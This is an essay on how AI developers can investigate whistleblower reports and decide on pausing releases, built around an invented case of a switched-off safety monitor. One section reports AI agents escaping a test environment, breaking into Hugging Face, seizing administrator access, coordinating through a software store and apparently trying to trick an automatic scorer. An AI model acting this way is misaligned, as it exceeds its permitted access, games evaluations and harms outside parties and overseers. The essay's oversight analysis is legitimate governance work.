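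If investigators spend 40% less on anonymous reports, they will confirm fewer of them even if the reports are just as good. The lower confirmation rate for anonymous reports in NAVEX's data is therefore a poor reason to take our engineer less seriously.

The subject of a report may be a better guide. Across all of NAVEX's customers, 69% of reports about product quality and safety were substantiated, as were 83% of those about imminent threats to people, animals or property. Neither category is much like a dispute over an AI test, but the figures suggest that alarming reports are not usually false.

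### Pause or carry on?

The company must decide by Tuesday morning whether to switch the monitor back on. By Thursday morning, with the monitor running again, the duty executive must decide whether to also pause this group of tests for three days while staff repeat a sample of the earlier runs. The schedule has no slack, so a pause would move the release from day 21 to day 24.

The numbers below are invented, and a real company should substitute its own:

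- A day's delay costs $2 million in lost sales and idle staff, so the pause costs $6 million.
- Running the monitor until the release costs $120,000, with or without a pause, because it slows the tests.
- If the model has a serious fault that the monitor could have caught, releasing it costs $200 million more than finding the fault first.
- The restored monitor has a 30% chance of revealing such a fault before the release. With the pause as well, the chance is 60%.

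The expected cost of each option is its price plus the expected loss from a fault that it misses. If the chance of a serious fault is 10%, for example, the expected cost of pausing is about $14.1 million: $6 million for the pause, $120,000 for the monitor, and $8 million in expected loss (10% × 40% × $200 million).

| Chance of a serious fault | Carry on unmonitored | Monitor on, same date | Monitor on, three-day pause |
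|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.0m | **$1.5m** | $6.9m |
| 5% | $10.0m | **$7.1m** | $10.1m |
| 10% | $20.0m | **$14.1m** | **$14.1m** |
| 20% | $40.0m | $28.1m | **$22.1m** |

Pausing is better than continuing without the monitor if the chance of a serious fault is above about 5%. Turning the monitor back on is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.2%, or one in 500. Once the monitor is on, a pause would uncover less, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%.

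This example assumes that if the monitor was off, there is a 15% chance that it would have caught something serious had it been running. Before reading the logs, the duty executive can only guess whether the engineer is right that it was off. If that chance is 34%, NAVEX's figure for anonymous reports, the chance of a hidden fault is about 5%, which is too low for a pause. If it is 69%, NAVEX's figure for product safety, the chance of a hidden fault is about 10%, which is right on the threshold. The executive can check the logs within an hour or so instead of choosing between these figures. In this case the logs show that the monitor was off, so the chance is 15% and the company should pause.

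The head of testing would dispute the 15%. If the right figure is 3%, the company should leave the monitor on and keep the date. Properly settling the disagreement will take more than three days, but the monitor can stay on regardless.

The result also depends on the other assumptions. If each day of delay costs $4 million, the threshold for a pause rises from 10% to about 20%, and the company should release on schedule. If a faulty release would cost $1 billion, the threshold falls to 2%. People outside the company would probably bear much of a loss that large, so a developer that counts only its own losses will pause too rarely.

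### Can any employee now stop a release?

Executives may object that this lets anyone hold up a release by filling in a form. They would be right if every safety report triggered a pause. The median organisation in NAVEX's data receives 1.65 reports a year per 100 employees. At that rate, a developer with 3,000 staff would receive about 50. If ten of those raised safety problems and each led to a three-day pause, the company would lose 30 days and $60 million a year. Someone who had lost an argument about a model could also keep filing reports until the company abandoned the launch.

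In the process described here, though, the engineer can only force the company to make a decision. The duty executive decides, after someone has checked a fact. If a third of the ten claims passed that check, the company would pause about three times a year, at a cost of $18 million, and less often if the cheap measures were sometimes enough. A pause should end after three days unless the duty executive renews it in writing, and a repeated claim should need new evidence to trigger another pause. The board should see every decision, including refusals, so that it can notice if a duty executive always says no.

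Some pauses will look like a waste even when they are justified. In the invented case, pausing is the right choice, but there is only a 15% chance of a serious fault and a 60% chance of finding it if it exists. More than nine times out of ten, the company would lose three days and find nothing. Managers who have seen this happen a few times will want to stop pausing. The duty executive should therefore write down the reasons on Thursday, before anyone knows the result, so that the board can judge the decision by what the company knew at the time.

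## Choosing an investigator and keeping the inquiry independent

By Thursday morning in the invented case, the duty executive has paused one group of tests for three days, and the company has confirmed from the logs that the monitor was off. Nobody knows yet who else was aware of it or whether the test scores are still valid. The company needs an investigator who understands test software, can start this week and has no stake in the findings. Hardly anyone meets all three requirements, so the company has to decide which missing one it can best make up for.

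Independence is the investigator's freedom from people with a stake in the finding. Being on the payroll is a poor guide to it. A company may let an employee follow the evidence anywhere, and may hire an expensive outside firm to look at a single week. Six questions are more informative:

1. Who appoints the investigator?
2. Who pays?
3. Who sets the scope?
4. Who controls access to the evidence?
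5. Who can edit the report?
6. Who can end the work?

The scope of the inquiry and the investigator's access probably matter more than who pays. Payment gets the most attention, but it rarely distinguishes one option from another because the company nearly always pays. An investigator can resist pressure over a conclusion or resign, but even an honest report can miss the problem if the investigator never saw the relevant logs.

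These are the usual answers for each kind of investigator. A good contract can change many of them.

| | Appoints | Pays | Sets scope | Controls evidence | Edits report | Can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliance staff** | executives | company | Compliance | managers | Compliance and lawyers | executives |
| **Senior safety officer** | chief executive | company | the officer | the officer | the officer | chief executive |
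| **Board committee with outside counsel** | committee | company | committee | executives, on the committee's orders | counsel and committee | committee |
| **Ombudsperson** | chief executive or board | company | ombudsperson | managers | usually no report | whoever appointed them |
| **Third-party evaluator** | company | company or donors | both, by agreement | company | evaluator, after the company's redactions | company |
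| **Regulator** | the law | taxpayers | regulator | regulator, by legal order | regulator | regulator or government |
| **Appointed monitor** | regulator or court | company | the order or settlement | monitor, under the order | monitor | regulator or court |

### What each investigator is good for

Compliance staff can start the same day, know how to keep names secret and cost almost nothing extra. They are a sensible choice for investigating whether a manager broke a rule, if the manager is not too senior. The company's own lawyers are a worse choice because they may later have to defend the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for this conflict of interest in late 2025, before OpenAI adopted its current policy.

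A senior safety officer, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, can judge a test score and keep confidential information inside the company, but may have approved what the whistleblower is complaining about. In a small company, the officer may have had a part in nearly every safety problem.

A board committee can give orders to executives, which neither of the first two can do. Outside lawyers are experienced interviewers, and the company can often keep what they learn confidential under legal privilege. But they tend to take weeks or months, need someone to explain the logs, and may hope for more work from the company.

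Staff can discuss a problem with a company ombudsperson confidentially and off the record. Under the profession's usual standards, ombudspersons do not conduct formal investigations, although public ombudsmen, who examine complaints against government bodies, often do. Before filing the report, our engineer might have found it useful to ask an ombudsperson which channel was safest. An ombudsperson who then investigated the head of testing would have to give up the informality that makes people willing to talk.

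Third-party evaluators can judge the scores too, but depend on the company's goodwill. Most have little experience of questioning people about misconduct.

Regulators can investigate without being invited, but the European Commission's deadlines run well past day 21. A monitor, an outsider appointed under a court order or settlement to check a company's conduct, usually arrives after the authorities have proved or settled a case. Monitors are useful for checking that a company keeps its promises over several years, but they are almost no help in deciding whether to release a model this month.

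### A law firm and a board committee: the WilmerHale review

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 after what Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) calls a loss of trust between directors and management, and reinstated him within days. On 8 December, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. When OpenAI announced the result in March 2024, it said that the firm had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. It also said that the committee had given WilmerHale the resources and authority needed for a comprehensive review.

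This case partly resembled an ordinary whistleblower case, because WilmerHale looked at management and governance issues that people had brought to the old board, as well as others that the firm found itself.

OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarizing WilmerHale's findings. The firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board's decision resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary leaves out what caused the breakdown, so readers cannot judge whether the old board had good reasons.

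There may be nothing more to publish. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker article, the inquiry produced no written report. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this, since it mentions several briefings to the committee and a "record" that WilmerHale developed, but no report.

On the six questions, the review does well on access and poorly on appointment. The committee belonged to a board that emerged from the deal to bring Altman back, and it had to decide whether rehiring him was right. It recommended that the full board endorse the rehiring. The committee may have been right, and the number of documents and interviews suggests serious work. But outsiders have to trust the judgment of people who would have been in an awkward position if they had reached the opposite conclusion.

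This kind of secrecy also leaves the matter unresolved. In May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest. It understood that the new board had created an audit committee to review such conflicts, including Altman's, but that OpenAI had disclosed no details. The House committee asked for a briefing and documents going back to 2015.

### Privilege against publication

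Lawyers often have a good reason to avoid a written report. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company keep communications with its lawyers confidential if they are made for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied this privilege to company lawyers' interviews with ordinary employees. If the company publishes the lawyers' findings, it may lose the privilege over the report and perhaps over the notes used to write it, and people who sue the company could then read them.

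Privilege helps an inquiry because the lawyers can tell directors bluntly that the company broke the law, which they might not do in a document that a plaintiff could obtain. But the privilege belongs to the company, so if our engineer gives an interview to the company's lawyer, the company can later hand the notes to a prosecutor or refuse to show them to the engineer.

Legal privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so test logs do not become secret just because a lawyer has read them. A company can therefore ask for a technical account of what happened, written with publication in mind, and a separate letter of legal advice, which it keeps confidential. Putting the whole inquiry under the lawyers is a mistake because the company may end up with findings that nobody can share with the safety team.

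### An evaluator on the premises: METR and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them escaped the test environment. Working as agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated and invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 37-page account and the outside researchers' 91-page account came out on the same day in August.

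The terms are unusually well documented, because OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

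OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. (This was a fair thing to ask, since some of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended.)

All seven questions were about the models and the test, so the investigators could examine why an agent joined the attack but not why OpenAI failed to stop it. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its repair plans were out of scope, as was how the behaviour arose in training.

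That omission was important. According to OpenAI's own technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using a software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. They shut the store down and made some fixes, and OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents got out again the next day. The alert falls within the dates that OpenAI gave the investigators, but their questions did not cover the decision to carry on.

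To its credit, OpenAI disclosed this itself and conceded that it could have responded faster to some early signals. It also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Still, the public has only OpenAI's account of the decision most like the one in our invented case, where someone knew about a problem and let the tests continue.

The investigators' access improved during the work. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of a break-in. In their drafts, the investigators noted the gaps in what they had been given, and OpenAI responded by inviting them back and eventually providing 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. Wijk and colleagues say that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. If they had stopped after the planned two days,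 they would have published a less accurate account in good faith.

The investigators also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, though Greenblatt's short summary of the report (2026) puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

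OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. The investigators state at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. This is a good practice because readers learn whether the redactions matter without learning the secrets. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone. For its earlier report on risks at four developers, METR said that the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but "had no editorial control". The companies' formal rights look much the same for both reports, but the pressure on the wording was probably greater for the OpenAI report.

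The investigators write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. This pressure can arise without any threat from OpenAI. One reader on LessWrong, an online forum, argued that an inquiry that depends on the company's goodwill should not be called independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return to follow up.

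This inquiry's analysis of the transcripts can reasonably be called independent, but it would be too generous to say the same of its scope. The access may also be fragile. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reports that METR's technical contact was one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed. The researchers fear the company will use the dismissals to restrict outside auditors, but OpenAI does not link the dismissals to METR.

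### Letting an organisation investigate itself, with a judge

The US government has a procedure, set out in Section 1213 of Title 5 of the US Code, for cases in which only the accused organisation has the knowledge to investigate. It starts when a government employee makes a disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency unrelated to the special counsels who prosecute politicians.

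The Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the disclosure is true. If so, the head of the agency concerned must investigate and report back within 60 days, though the Special Counsel often agrees to more time. The agency head must sign the report, which must explain how the agency investigated, what evidence it obtained, which rules anyone broke and what the agency will do about it.

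The whistleblower then has 15 days to comment on the report. This step takes little effort and is valuable because the whistleblower often knows which question the agency avoided. The Special Counsel decides whether the report is complete and whether its findings "appear reasonable", and sends everything to the president and Congress. Most of it also goes into a public file.

The office typically receives well over a thousand disclosures a year and refers fewer than a tenth of them. Agencies confirm at least part of the allegation in most of the cases referred. But the Special Counsel has already discarded the weaker disclosures, and the agencies know that someone will check their work. The high confirmation rate therefore does not show that organisations are happy to find fault with themselves, and it is not comparable with the 44% of hotline reports that NAVEX's customers substantiate.

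A dispute over veterans' hospitals shows what the check can add. In June 2014, Special Counsel Carolyn Lerner wrote to President Obama that the Department of Veterans Affairs kept confirming whistleblowers' claims while denying that patients had suffered, which she called a "harmless error" defence. At one mental health facility in Massachusetts, a resident's file contained only one psychiatric note for about eight years, yet the department's medical inspectors did not accept that the neglect had affected the patient's care. Lerner had no new facts, but she judged that the conclusion did not follow from the department's own evidence. The head of testing's argument that the scores are fine even though the monitor was off has the same form. It may be true, but it should not be accepted until someone outside the test team finds it reasonable.

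The procedure's weakness is that the Special Counsel cannot order an agency to investigate properly or correct anything. An agency that does not mind embarrassment can submit a poor report and wait out the criticism.

### The power to remove the investigator

Both the Special Counsel and the inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal departments from the inside, had legal protection against dismissal in 2025. On 24 January, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities, although the law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In September, a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued, reasoning that the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again after 30 days.

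In February, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, Paul Martin, published a report warning that cuts at the agency had put nearly $500 million of food aid at risk. The White House dismissed him the next day without giving a reason. The dismissal could discourage other inspectors from publishing criticism, even though the timing does not prove that the report caused it.

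The president fired the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in the same month. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the email firing him mentioned none of these. A district judge ordered that he stay in office. While there, he challenged the mass dismissal of recently hired federal workers and won temporary reinstatement for thousands of them. Then an appeals court let his removal take effect, and he stopped contesting it. By the end of April, under new leadership, the office was dropping those workers' complaints.

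Whoever can end an inquiry can therefore also change its result, even if ending it breaks the rules and a court later says so. An AI company's internal investigator has far weaker protection than either of these officials. Few companies would act so bluntly, and they rarely need to. They can move a compliance officer to another project, let a contract expire or announce that the inquiry has achieved its purpose.

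### Do independent investigators find different things?

The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Normally, each plant chose and paid its own environmental auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

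Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also polluted less.

This strongly supports taking the first two of the six questions seriously, but the researchers changed several things at once, so the repeat measurements may account for much of the improvement. Pollution is also easier to measure than the reliability of a safety test, because two honest experts should agree on the reading from a chimney but may well disagree about the test's scores.

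In AI, the Hugging Face incident allows a rough comparison of internal and outside inquiries, because OpenAI and an outside team both wrote about it. Their accounts of the agents' motive differ somewhat. OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material useful for their tasks, including solutions. The outside team, Wijk and colleagues, concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal answers. Trying to trick the scorer is arguably more worrying than looking for answers. But the two explanations overlap, and OpenAI had the outside team's findings when it wrote its own account, so this is weak evidence that independence changed the result. OpenAI also disclosed the most embarrassing facts about itself, which shows that a company's own account doesn't always leave such facts out.

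There appears to be no good study comparing how internal and outside investigators handle similar whistleblower reports. Comparing their raw substantiation rates would be misleading, because companies tend to hire outsiders for the most serious cases. I expect independence to matter most when findings depend on judgement and managers have a lot at stake, but this is an inference from the evidence from Gujarat and common sense.

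### Who should investigate the switched-off monitor

In the invented case, the board's safety committee consists of two directors who are neither executives nor major investors. The committee should appoint two people from a third-party evaluator to examine the scores, and an outside lawyer to find out who decided what. The evaluators write a technical account that the company can publish. The lawyer writes privileged advice and does not supervise the evaluators.

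Compliance could establish who switched off the monitor, but it can't assess the scores, which the release depends on. The company's safety officer could assess them, but probably approved the test plan. A law firm working alone would need the test team to explain the evidence. The Commission might not investigate at all, and if it did, it would not finish in time.

The one serious difficulty is speed. OpenAI reached an agreement with the investigators eight days after it publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Our company can't spare eight days on a contract, so it needs to sign one, with confidentiality terms and a fee, before any report arrives. The evaluators could then receive the copied logs on Friday, day 4, and deliver a written interim finding by day 14. The pause moves the release to day 24, which leaves ten days to act on what they find.

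If no such contract exists, the committee should appoint an engineer from another product team, tell the engineer's manager to stay out of the inquiry, and have the evaluators check the work later. This is worse than using the evaluators from the start, but much better than asking the head of testing to investigate.

The contract should answer the six questions as follows:

| Question | Term |
|---|---|
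| Who appoints? | The safety committee, without a recommendation from the executive who set the release date |
| Who pays? | The company, through a fixed fee that does not depend on the finding |
| Who sets the scope? | The committee, after the whistleblower has commented on the draft questions; evaluators may add a question |
| Who controls access? | An administrator outside the test team; the report lists every refused request |
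| Who edits? | Evaluators; the company may remove secrets and names, and evaluators state whether the cuts matter |
| Who can end the work? | Only the committee, in writing, with reasons to the full board |

The practice of inviting the whistleblower's comments comes from the Special Counsel's procedure. The engineer can comment through the anonymous channel, first on the investigation's questions and then on the draft finding. If the questions cover only deliberate rule-breaking, the engineer is the person most likely to notice that they are too narrow. The evaluators should also interview all six people who can read the logs, so that an interview doesn't identify anyone as the whistleblower.

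The evaluators will need the test team's help to understand the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, lets the aircraft's manufacturer help gather facts because nobody else knows the machine as well, but excludes it from the analysis and from deciding the probable cause. Under the same rule, the head of testing can explain how the runs work and submit a written argument that the scores are sound, but the evaluators write the conclusion.

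Outsiders could leak secrets, as executives may object, but OpenAI let three of them read the unedited reasoning of an unreleased model on its own premises, and kept the right to redact. The company can also afford an evaluator for each of the roughly three reports a year that pass the first check of the facts, though executives may complain about the cost. Even the $400,000 of computing in the Hugging Face inquiry would equal only about five hours of delay at the invented rate of $2 million a day, and this case has far less to read.

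The last term in the table is the hardest to enforce, because the chief executive could pressure the committee, and the directors may want to keep their seats. The contract should therefore also let the evaluators say publicly that the company ended their work early, without revealing their findings.

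## Investigating a disputed technical judgement

The outside lawyer in the invented case has an easier job than the two evaluators, because the lawyer should be able to find out from messages and interviews who knew that the monitor was off. The evaluators have to work out whether the test scores can be trusted, and the head of testing, who knows the tests better than they do, insists that the scores can be.

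If the framework had never mentioned a monitor, nobody would have broken a rule. Investigators who looked only for violations could close the case quickly, even though the scores would be just as doubtful. Many safety disclosures at AI developers are like this. The whistleblower thinks colleagues have underestimated a risk, but doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct.

### Facts, reasoning and acceptable risk

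Investigators can split such a disclosure into three questions. The first is whether the people who made the decision had the facts. In the invented case they did not, because the draft safety report wrongly stated that monitoring was on throughout. A lawyer can usually settle this question from documents.

The head of testing argues that switching off the monitor cannot change a score, because the monitor only observes the model. That is true unless the model sometimes earned a good score by getting around its restrictions while the monitor was off. Only someone who understands the tests can judge whether the argument is sound.

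Investigators should determine whether the remaining risk was acceptable under the safety framework. Some risk remains even after careful analysis, and somebody has to decide whether to take it. Experts can estimate the size of the risk, but the framework should set the limit, and a named person should be accountable for applying it. If the framework is vague, investigators should report that instead of inventing a limit.

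OpenAI's review of safety concerns checks only whether the right people had the facts. At Anthropic, a complaint about poor reasoning may not count as a breach of the company's framework. Anthropic's staff can criticise a draft risk report, and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then to the board. But Anthropic doesn't promise to answer the comments, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also decide whether the assessment is good enough. Outside reviewers must say where they disagree with a risk report, but Anthropic requires outside review only in some cases, mainly when it has removed important information from a public report on its most capable models.

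### How nuclear regulators challenge their own agency

The NRC has a procedure for employees who think the agency has made a technical mistake, separate from its process for sorting allegations. An employee or contractor files a Differing Professional Opinion against an established technical, legal or policy position. If the position is still in draft, staff use the quicker non-concurrence process, in which a reviewer formally refuses to agree to a document. A directive (NRC, 2023) sets out the full procedure for Differing Professional Opinions, and the NRC shortened the deadlines in March 2026.

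Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally have to raise the matter with managers first. If that fails, they fill in a form that an AI developer could copy almost unchanged. They describe the agency's position, the alternative view, what could happen if the agency keeps its position, and what it should do instead. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, list the expertise needed to judge it, and may suggest panel members in order of preference. They can do this during working hours. Someone who wants confidentiality can file through a manager, but the NRC sends fully anonymous submissions to other channels.

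A programme manager screens the form and may try to settle the matter by bringing the dissenter and the decision-maker together. If that doesn't settle it, a panel, normally of three people, reviews it. If the dissenter provides a list of names, one member comes from that list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and can't be the dissenter's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The NRC tries to keep anyone who helped form the disputed position off the panel as far as possible.

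The panel begins by writing a short summary of the issues and asking the dissenter to agree to it. Agreeing on the summary makes it harder for the panel to replace the dissenter's question with an easier one, and stops the dissenter from adding new complaints halfway through. The panel then reads records, interviews people and consults outside experts if necessary. It should ignore the dissenter's motives and qualifications.

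Panels can be thorough. In the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), about a nuclear plant in Washington State, the panel ruled on each claim separately, even the minor claim that an inspection report failed to show who had first noticed a problem. The panel found that claim unsubstantiated.

The panel only makes recommendations. The director of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision and must give written reasons and set dates for any follow-up work. This is the weakest part of the design, because the person who decides runs the office whose judgement is in question. Employees can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners who head the agency. Contractors can't appeal. A dissenter who loses still has to carry out work based on the decision.

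Once the case is closed, the dissenter can ask the NRC to publish the file, with or without their name. Managers decide whether to publish it and what to remove. The file includes the original submission, the panel's report and the decision, and the NRC keeps it for 30 years.

These were the time goals before 2026:

| Step | Business days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Attempt to settle informally | 10 |
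| Choosing the panel | 10 |
| Panel's report | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| **Total** | **135** |
| Filing an appeal | 15 |
| Decision on the appeal | 77 |

With an appeal, a dispute could last more than ten months and still be on schedule.

### What happened to the dissenters

Few people have used the process. The NRC (2014) counted 28 filings since 2004 and 24 decisions, although only 15% of its staff said they would be unwilling to file. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* lists one filing in 2015, four in 2016 and eleven in 2017. There appears to be no published count of how often the dissenter won, the figure a developer would most want.

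The NRC surveyed the 12 dissenters who still worked there about the process, and nine replied. All nine said that managers had heard their views, eight found the panel independent and knowledgeable, and seven thought the process had added value to the final decision. These results are encouraging, but the survey did not cover dissenters who had left the agency, including any who left in disgust.

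An earlier official review, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), was much harsher. Auditors interviewed 27 employees who had experience of the process. Only nine believed that anyone had directly addressed their issue, though 18 would use the process again. One case had been open for about nine years. In another, a panel member had to check his or her own calculations. One director took seven months to make a decision that was due within seven days of the panel's report. Another panel ruled against the dissenter but recommended improvements, which the office director accepted and a division director then ignored. The NRC rewrote the process in 2004, partly in response to the audit.

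Dissenters may also win the technical argument without changing the decision. After one of two emergency generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona exploded during a test, the NRC let the owner run the reactor with only one generator for up to 62 days, instead of the ten its licence allowed. Staff filed dissents, and Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, reports that the panel found some of the risk assumptions not cautious enough. Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, summed up the outcome in the subtitle "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong". The NRC could still have been right to let the reactor run, since a flawed analysis doesn't prove that the risk was unacceptable. But a decision-maker who defends a decision on those grounds should first redo the analysis.

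### Faster reviews for smaller risks

Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected over 400 concerns about the NRC's two dissent processes. Dissenters mainly doubted that the processes were effective, while the managers who had to decide mainly thought that they used too much staff time. Harrison proposed keeping filing as easy as before but matching the effort spent on each case to the importance of the issue. A minor dispute might need only one reviewer, and a repeated one might need no panel.

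Others later made the same argument but emphasized speed more. Congress told the NRC to keep the effect of dissent on its schedules in proportion to the safety significance of the issue. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) argued that the agency should hear differing views without letting them use disproportionate resources.

According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now aims to resolve a Differing Professional Opinion in 11 to 21 business days, instead of 135. Reviewers work on the dispute full time rather than alongside their normal duties, and staff use a screening tool to rank each issue by its safety significance. Two trials took an average of 7.5 business days, but both used the quicker process for draft documents.

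Full-time reviewers are an obvious improvement. Ranking issues by severity is riskier, because many of these disputes are about how dangerous something is. A screener who shares the agency's view will rank the issue as minor and give it a brief review, which is less likely to find a mistake. An AI developer should therefore use the whistleblower's own rating until someone independent has a reason to lower it.

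### NASA after Columbia

NASA chose a different design after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The accident investigation board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

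NASA now separates responsibility for a project's cost and schedule from technical authority, which belongs to engineering, safety and medical specialists outside the project manager's chain of command. If someone formally dissents from a decision, the two sides write a joint document listing the facts they agree on, the points in dispute, and each side's reasons and recommendations. They send it to the next level of management, and it can go up to the head of NASA if necessary. Harrison notes that NASA also allows anonymous dissent and has an ombudsman, but uses only staff surveys to measure how well its system works.

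The joint document is probably quicker than a panel, and it shows whether the two sides disagree about the same thing. But the managers above them may share an interest in keeping to the schedule. At an AI developer, for example, the chief executive may have announced the release date.

Dissent worked fairly well in a 2006 NASA launch decision, even though the dissenters lost. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery before a redesign of some of the foam on its fuel tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two recorded their objections but did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely. The safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right, but regardless of the outcome, he knew the facts, answered the dissenters' argument and took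 responsibility for the risk.

### Who has to prove what

Before a release, the whistleblower should have to give a specific reason for doubt, with some evidence. The company should then have to show that its judgement is sound, because it has most of the evidence and can run tests to get more, while the whistleblower may soon lose access to the logs. The consequences of a delay are also fairly predictable, but some releases are impossible to undo. For example, if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can keep a copy.

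The standard for releasing a model has to be lower than proof that it is safe, because no series of tests can rule out every fault and requiring proof would block every release. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause or enable certain catastrophes. It says that it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, but it promises to require such an argument, and to delay if necessary, when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

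After a release, people rely on the model, and withdrawing it can hurt them. For example, a hospital might lose a tool its staff use every day. Real use has also produced evidence that did not exist before. A whistleblower who wants the company to withdraw the model should therefore need stronger evidence than one who wanted to delay its release. A specific and credible doubt should still be enough to justify less disruptive measures, such as disabling one feature or adding a monitor.

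An exception should apply if the company approved the release based on false or incomplete information. In that case, the company never met its burden and should have to meet it now. Otherwise, a developer could make a whistleblower's task harder by releasing the model before answering the report.

### A technical panel for the invented case

The engineer first submits one page through the anonymous channel. The engineer might claim that the company cannot rely on the scores from the unmonitored runs, because the model may have earned some of them by getting around its restrictions. The head of testing replies in one page. Compliance, acting as go-between, then produces a joint sheet of agreed facts and remaining disputes, as at NASA.

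Next, both sides agree on what evidence would settle the matter. Suppose the test software saved a full record of 300 unmonitored runs. The panel can run the monitor over these records without repeating the tests, and check by hand whatever it flags. Before anyone sees the results, the engineer and the head of testing accept these rules:

| Runs in which the model got around a restriction | Consequence |
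|---|---|
| None | The scores stand |
| 1 or 2 | The panel removes those runs and recalculates; the scores stand if they remain within the framework's limit |
| 3 or more | The company repeats all the tests in this group with the monitor on |

The choice of three is somewhat arbitrary, but agreeing on it in advance is better than arguing about it once everyone knows who would benefit.

The number of records matters too. If the model got around a restriction in 1% of runs, there is about a 95% chance that at least one case would appear among 300 records. With only 60 records, the rate would have to be 5% for the panel to have the same chance of seeing a case. The monitor can also miss cases. If it catches half of them, a clean result from 300 records rules out a rate of about 2% rather than 1%. The panel should therefore also read some unflagged records.

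A clean result does not rule out a serious fault. When the duty executive decided to pause the tests, the estimated chance of such a fault was 15%, and the pause and the restored monitor had a 60% chance of revealing it if it existed. If they reveal nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 7%. The panel cannot settle by further calculation whether that risk is acceptable, because the answer depends on the framework.

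The panel's three members are the two evaluators and one engineer from inside the company. The NRC lets dissenters suggest names, but doing so could expose an anonymous whistleblower when only six people could have written the report. The safety committee should instead offer a list of eight qualified colleagues who do not work for the head of testing or the executive who set the date. The whistleblower crosses out anyone they distrust, and the committee chooses the engineer from the rest.

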